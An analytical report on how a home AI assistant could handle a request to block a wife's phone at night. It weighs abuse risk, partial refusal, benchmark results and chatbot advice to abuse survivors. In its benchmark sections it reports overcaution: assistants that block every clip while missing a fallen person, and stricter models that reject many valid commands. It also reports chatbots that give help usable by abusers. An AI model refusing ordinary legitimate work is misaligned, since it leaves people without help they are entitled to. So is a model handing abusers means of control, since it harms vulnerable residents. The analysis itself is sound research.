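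Even when the message goes to the right person, it can provoke violence, because she may confront her husband or he may read it on her phone. Alshehri and colleagues point out that abusers tend to become more aggressive when victims start to act. A message that mentioned possible abuse would be at least as risky as a note about it in the household's history.

The best response is to limit what the assistant says and when. It can give a routine notice, such as "Wi-Fi is off on this phone until 7am", in the same words for every household, and leave anything further until the phone's user asks. If she asks why her connection stops at ten, the assistant should tell her truthfully that the account holder set a schedule. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since the account holder may be in the room when she asks.

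He may also find her question later in the activity history. Alshehri and colleagues compare two proposals for handling that history. Regularly deleting old entries would hide a victim's plans but also destroy her evidence, and keeping everything permanently would have the opposite effects. A possible compromise is to keep a lasting record of changes to devices but let each person delete their own questions. Her attempts to lift the block would still appear in that record, so she would need to know this before trying.

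Some researchers have proposed giving support services emergency access to a home's devices. Alshehri and colleagues object that this makes decisions for the user and may compromise the privacy of ordinary households. False alarms are another reason against it. If about one flag in 18 is right, as in the earlier worked example, an assistant that contacted outsiders after every flag would report about 17 innocent households for each abusive one. The assistant should contact a support service only if the affected person asks it to.

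### Declining part of the request, or all of it

An assistant could set the ten o'clock block but decline to stop the wife from lifting it. It might say, "I've scheduled the block. Your wife will still be able to lift it." An abusive husband would then not get the most harmful part of his request. If his wife really did ask to be locked out for her own good, she can ask again from her own account, which takes one more sentence. An abuser could frighten her into asking, so her request would not prove that she agreed freely.

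Partial refusal can be dangerous when the user needs secrecy. Suppose a survivor asks for an alert when the front door opens and adds that her husband mustn't find out. If the assistant set up the alert but declined to hide it, he could discover it. She would be safer with no alert than with one she wrongly believed was hidden. The assistant therefore has to explain what it won't do before setting up the alert, and let her decide whether she still wants it.

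Refusing the whole request is the response that harms a legitimate user most. A carer might lose an alert she depends on, and a survivor might be unable to lock out a violent former partner. The signals alone are too weak to justify refusal. It makes more sense when the requester states the harm he intends, for instance that he wants his wife offline so that she can't ring her sister, or the doors locked so that she can't leave. Such a statement is much stronger evidence than a pattern of commands.

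The usual objection to refusing is that the requester can simply use the app, and this is largely correct. A man who administers the router can probably set the same block himself in a few minutes, so the refusal prevents much less harm than it seems to. A wrong refusal also does less harm, because a parent can use the app too, though this is less true of somebody who relies on voice control because of a disability. A refusal may still stop an abuser who doesn't know how to find the setting, and it may make an honest person think about what he has asked for.

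The objection is a better argument for putting safeguards in the device, where they would apply however the command arrives. If the router gave every adult an override, the husband would face the same limit in the app as in the conversation. But manufacturers would have to enforce such rules more reliably than they have enforced others. Alshehri and colleagues cite a test of 19 popular smart-home devices in which 16 had trouble cutting off people whose access the owner had revoked. Stephenson and colleagues found a case in which a man changed the password on his Ring doorbell twice and his former partner could still access the doorbell.

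A refusal can also make things worse for the affected person if the requester blames her for it. The assistant should keep its refusal brief, avoid accusing him and not store a note about suspected abuse. It can say that it won't cut off another adult's connection without her agreement. This may irritate an abuser, but it doesn't suggest that she has said anything.

### What tests of home assistants measure

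Several recent benchmarks test whether a language model rejects a household command, or asks about it, when it should. Their results give some idea of how reliably an assistant could carry out the responses above, although none of the benchmarks is about abuse.

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes. Many are "invalid", meaning they refer to a device or function that doesn't exist, such as an oven in a kitchen without one. The model receives a full list of the devices and what they can do, so it has the information it needs.

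GPT-4o correctly rejected 79.07% of invalid commands about one device. When a command covered several devices and every part was invalid, it got none completely right. Adding four worked examples to its instructions raised the two figures to 87.10% and 61.86%. The test included only 97 of these wholly invalid multi-device commands, and newer models may well do better. Still, models made many mistakes even though recognising that an oven doesn't exist is much easier than recognising that a wife hasn't consented.

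Making a model stricter can also make it fail on more legitimate requests. Jin and colleagues tested their system on the same benchmark with a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's rejection rate for invalid single commands rose from 14.07% to 87.04%, but the share of valid single commands it carried out correctly fell from 66.96% to 50.40%. It therefore handled about a quarter fewer legitimate requests than before.

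For each action, their system checks that the room exists, that the device is in the room and that the device can do what the user wants. In an example from the paper, a user's request covers a bedroom lamp, a kitchen dehumidifier and the front-door lock. The system turns on the lamp, reports that there is no dehumidifier and locks the door. Locking the door passes all three checks, as would the block on the wife's phone, and none of the checks concerns who is inside.

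*SMH-Bench* reports more encouraging results on asking for details. In one category, the model receives an ambiguous request, such as a complaint that the dining room feels like a steamer, and must either choose a reasonable action or ask for details. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 92.0%. Most models did better when they could look up the state of the home as they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rose from 61.3% to 91.3%.

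Standing rules were harder, and even the best model got only 70.7% of them right. This matters for safeguards because an end date or an exception for one person makes a rule more complicated. The scoring also gives developers no reason to add these safeguards. It compares each rule's trigger with a reference answer and penalises changes to devices the user didn't mention, so a model might lose marks for adding an unrequested end date.

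*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot, is the most direct test of the choice between acting, asking and blocking. To study stray speech and text, such as a television voice that sounds like a command, the researchers filmed scripted scenes in a home and asked whether an assistant should carry out a particular action in each. They scored 17 clips. The assistant should act in three of them, including one in which somebody really falls and needs help, and should not act in the other 14.

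An assistant that blocked everything would score 14 out of 17, or 82.4%, while ignoring the person on the floor. In the most accurate arrangement of language models, three copies of a model took different roles and voted to block every clip. All nine arrangements missed the fall, and they nearly always failed to carry out the other two necessary actions. According to the paper's text, all nine failed on all three actions, but its results table shows a single success for one arrangement.

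In one set-up, one model asked the user about all 17 clips and was right only once. When the researchers ran the model repeatedly, it changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips, so its questions seem to reflect instability more than deliberate caution.

With only 17 clips, a few more scenes could change each result considerably. The models were also fairly small, so the results don't show what a leading commercial model would do. The lesson about scoring still applies to household commands. When most clips call for no action, an assistant that never acts looks accurate. With household commands the imbalance is reversed, because nearly all of them are legitimate. If 1% of requests were abusive, an assistant that obeyed every request would be right 99% of the time without preventing any abuse. A useful test would have to separately count the harm prevented and the ordinary commands completed,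 as Zhang and colleagues do for their own problem.

None of these benchmarks appears to include a resident harmed by a valid command. The closest case is a single clip in *PromptShield Home* in which two occupants want different things and the right response is to ask or to block. Lyu and colleagues varied the relationship between an abuser and his target, but they tested written messages without any devices.

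Researchers could adapt Zhang and colleagues' method to fill the gap. Some of the clips in that study come in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether a person has fallen or is holding a yoga pose. Researchers could likewise pair the husband whose wife asked for the block with the husband whose wife objected, and give the assistant only what it would know in a real home. In many pairs the assistant couldn't tell the two cases apart, so the best response would be one that works reasonably well in both.

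### Published rules and the Wi-Fi request

Model developers publish general rules for cases like this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one requester in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse them. Others are worth doing even if most requesters have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large. The constitution also asks Claude to care about people in a conversation who aren't giving it instructions.

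When a man asks to block his wife's phone, an assistant can weigh the harm it might prevent against the harm of a false alarm. This is difficult because nobody knows what share of the people who make this request are controlling their wives. But the reasoning favours a response that is suitable whether or not he is controlling her, such as setting the block and leaving her able to lift it.

In Anthropic's document, a clear statement of bad intent changes what Claude should do. Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, for instance, but not to somebody who says he wants to steal his grandmother's money. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, similarly said that a model should be more cautious when a user reveals an illicit purpose, and may refuse help it would otherwise give. Under either set of rules, an assistant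 should refuse a husband who says he wants to stop his wife from calling for help. Most people give no reason for a request, though, and his would be harder to classify if he gave none.

The makers of home systems influence the outcome more than these rules do, because they decide what each account can change. If the wife is a Member in the Google Home app with both switches off, she already can't lift the block. Her husband can say "block this phone at ten" without asking the assistant to stop her from lifting it, which would have been the most suspicious part of his request.

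An assistant that examines only his words would therefore miss that she loses her override. It would do better to check her permissions before creating the rule. If she is an adult with no control over the rule, the assistant could offer to give her that control, or at least include a visible notice. Alshehri and colleagues recommend going further and giving partners equal access to shared devices by default.

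Equal access also has a drawback, because a survivor who administers the account would have to share control with the man she fears, and he could undo whatever she did to protect herself. She needs a way to remove him, which the document-based procedure in California's SB 50 is meant to provide. Where that law doesn't apply, or where she still lives with him, equal access may protect her less than sole control would. Equal access is probably still the better default, because the person with sole control of the devices in an abusive household is often the abuser.

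A reasonable assistant could handle the original request without deciding whether the husband is an abuser. It would schedule the block, keep his wife's override, show her a routine notice and tell him that it has done so. It would also ask him how long the rule should last. If he then insisted that she must not be able to lift the block, the assistant would decline that part and say that she could request that restriction herself.

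### When the affected person asks for help

The wife may use the same assistant. She might ask why her phone loses its connection at ten, or how to restore it, and a poor answer could put her in danger.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied how well four chatbots answer questions about this kind of abuse. They collected the questions from published research, Reddit and Quora. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are general-purpose models, while Ruth and Aimee are built for people experiencing partner abuse. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The prompts asked for answers that put the survivor's safety first.

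Two researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using guidance from support organisations and other authoritative sources. They found 86% of the answers imperfect in at least one respect. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The chatbots designed for survivors did no better overall than the general-purpose ones.

"Unsafe" covers missing warnings as well as bad advice, so these figures don't mean that most answers told survivors to do something reckless. The researchers counted 88 times when an answer left out a warning not to alert the abuser while collecting evidence, the most common omission. In 80 cases, the answer didn't mention that changing a setting or an account could make him escalate. An assistant that carelessly notifies an affected person creates the same risks.

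Some of the advice was unsuitable for a shared home. The models suggested securing the Wi-Fi 19 times when the abuser lived with the victim or had spyware on her phone. An abuser who lives with her probably knows the new password or can demand it, and changing it may anger him. The models also recommended changing the passwords on shared accounts, which is often impossible when he controls the account.

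The researchers then asked 114 survivors of this kind of abuse to rate some of the answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. But their ratings were no higher for answers that the experts considered perfect, although there were only 22 such answers to compare. A survivor might therefore follow an unsafe answer as readily as a safe one. In their comments, the survivors mentioned fear of escalation 72 times and complained 71 times that an answer was overwhelming. Most of those complaints were about Ruth, which gave one person a 692-word reply.

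The study used older models without extended reasoning, and each question got a single answer with no follow-up. Newer models may include more of the missing warnings. Even so, the errors suggest how a home assistant should respond when the wife asks how to get her Wi-Fi back. Before giving any steps, it should warn her that the account holder might notice a change and might be able to see her question. It could then suggest that she contact a domestic violence advocate from a device he can't check. All this should fit in a few sentences.

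An assistant can't assume that everyone who asks for such help is a victim. Prakash and colleagues also tried questions that seemed to come from abusers, and all four systems gave help that an abuser could use. Ruth and Aimee, the two built for survivors, answered about two-thirds of these questions. An assistant would therefore need to be as careful about what it reveals in a special mode for survivors as it is elsewhere.

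Good advice may also be hard to act on. For a wife who loses her Wi-Fi every night, her own phone plan might be the most useful way to stay online. When GPT-4o suggested a separate plan in the study, one participant replied that this would be difficult because her spouse paid the bills, and that he might argue with her about why she wanted one.
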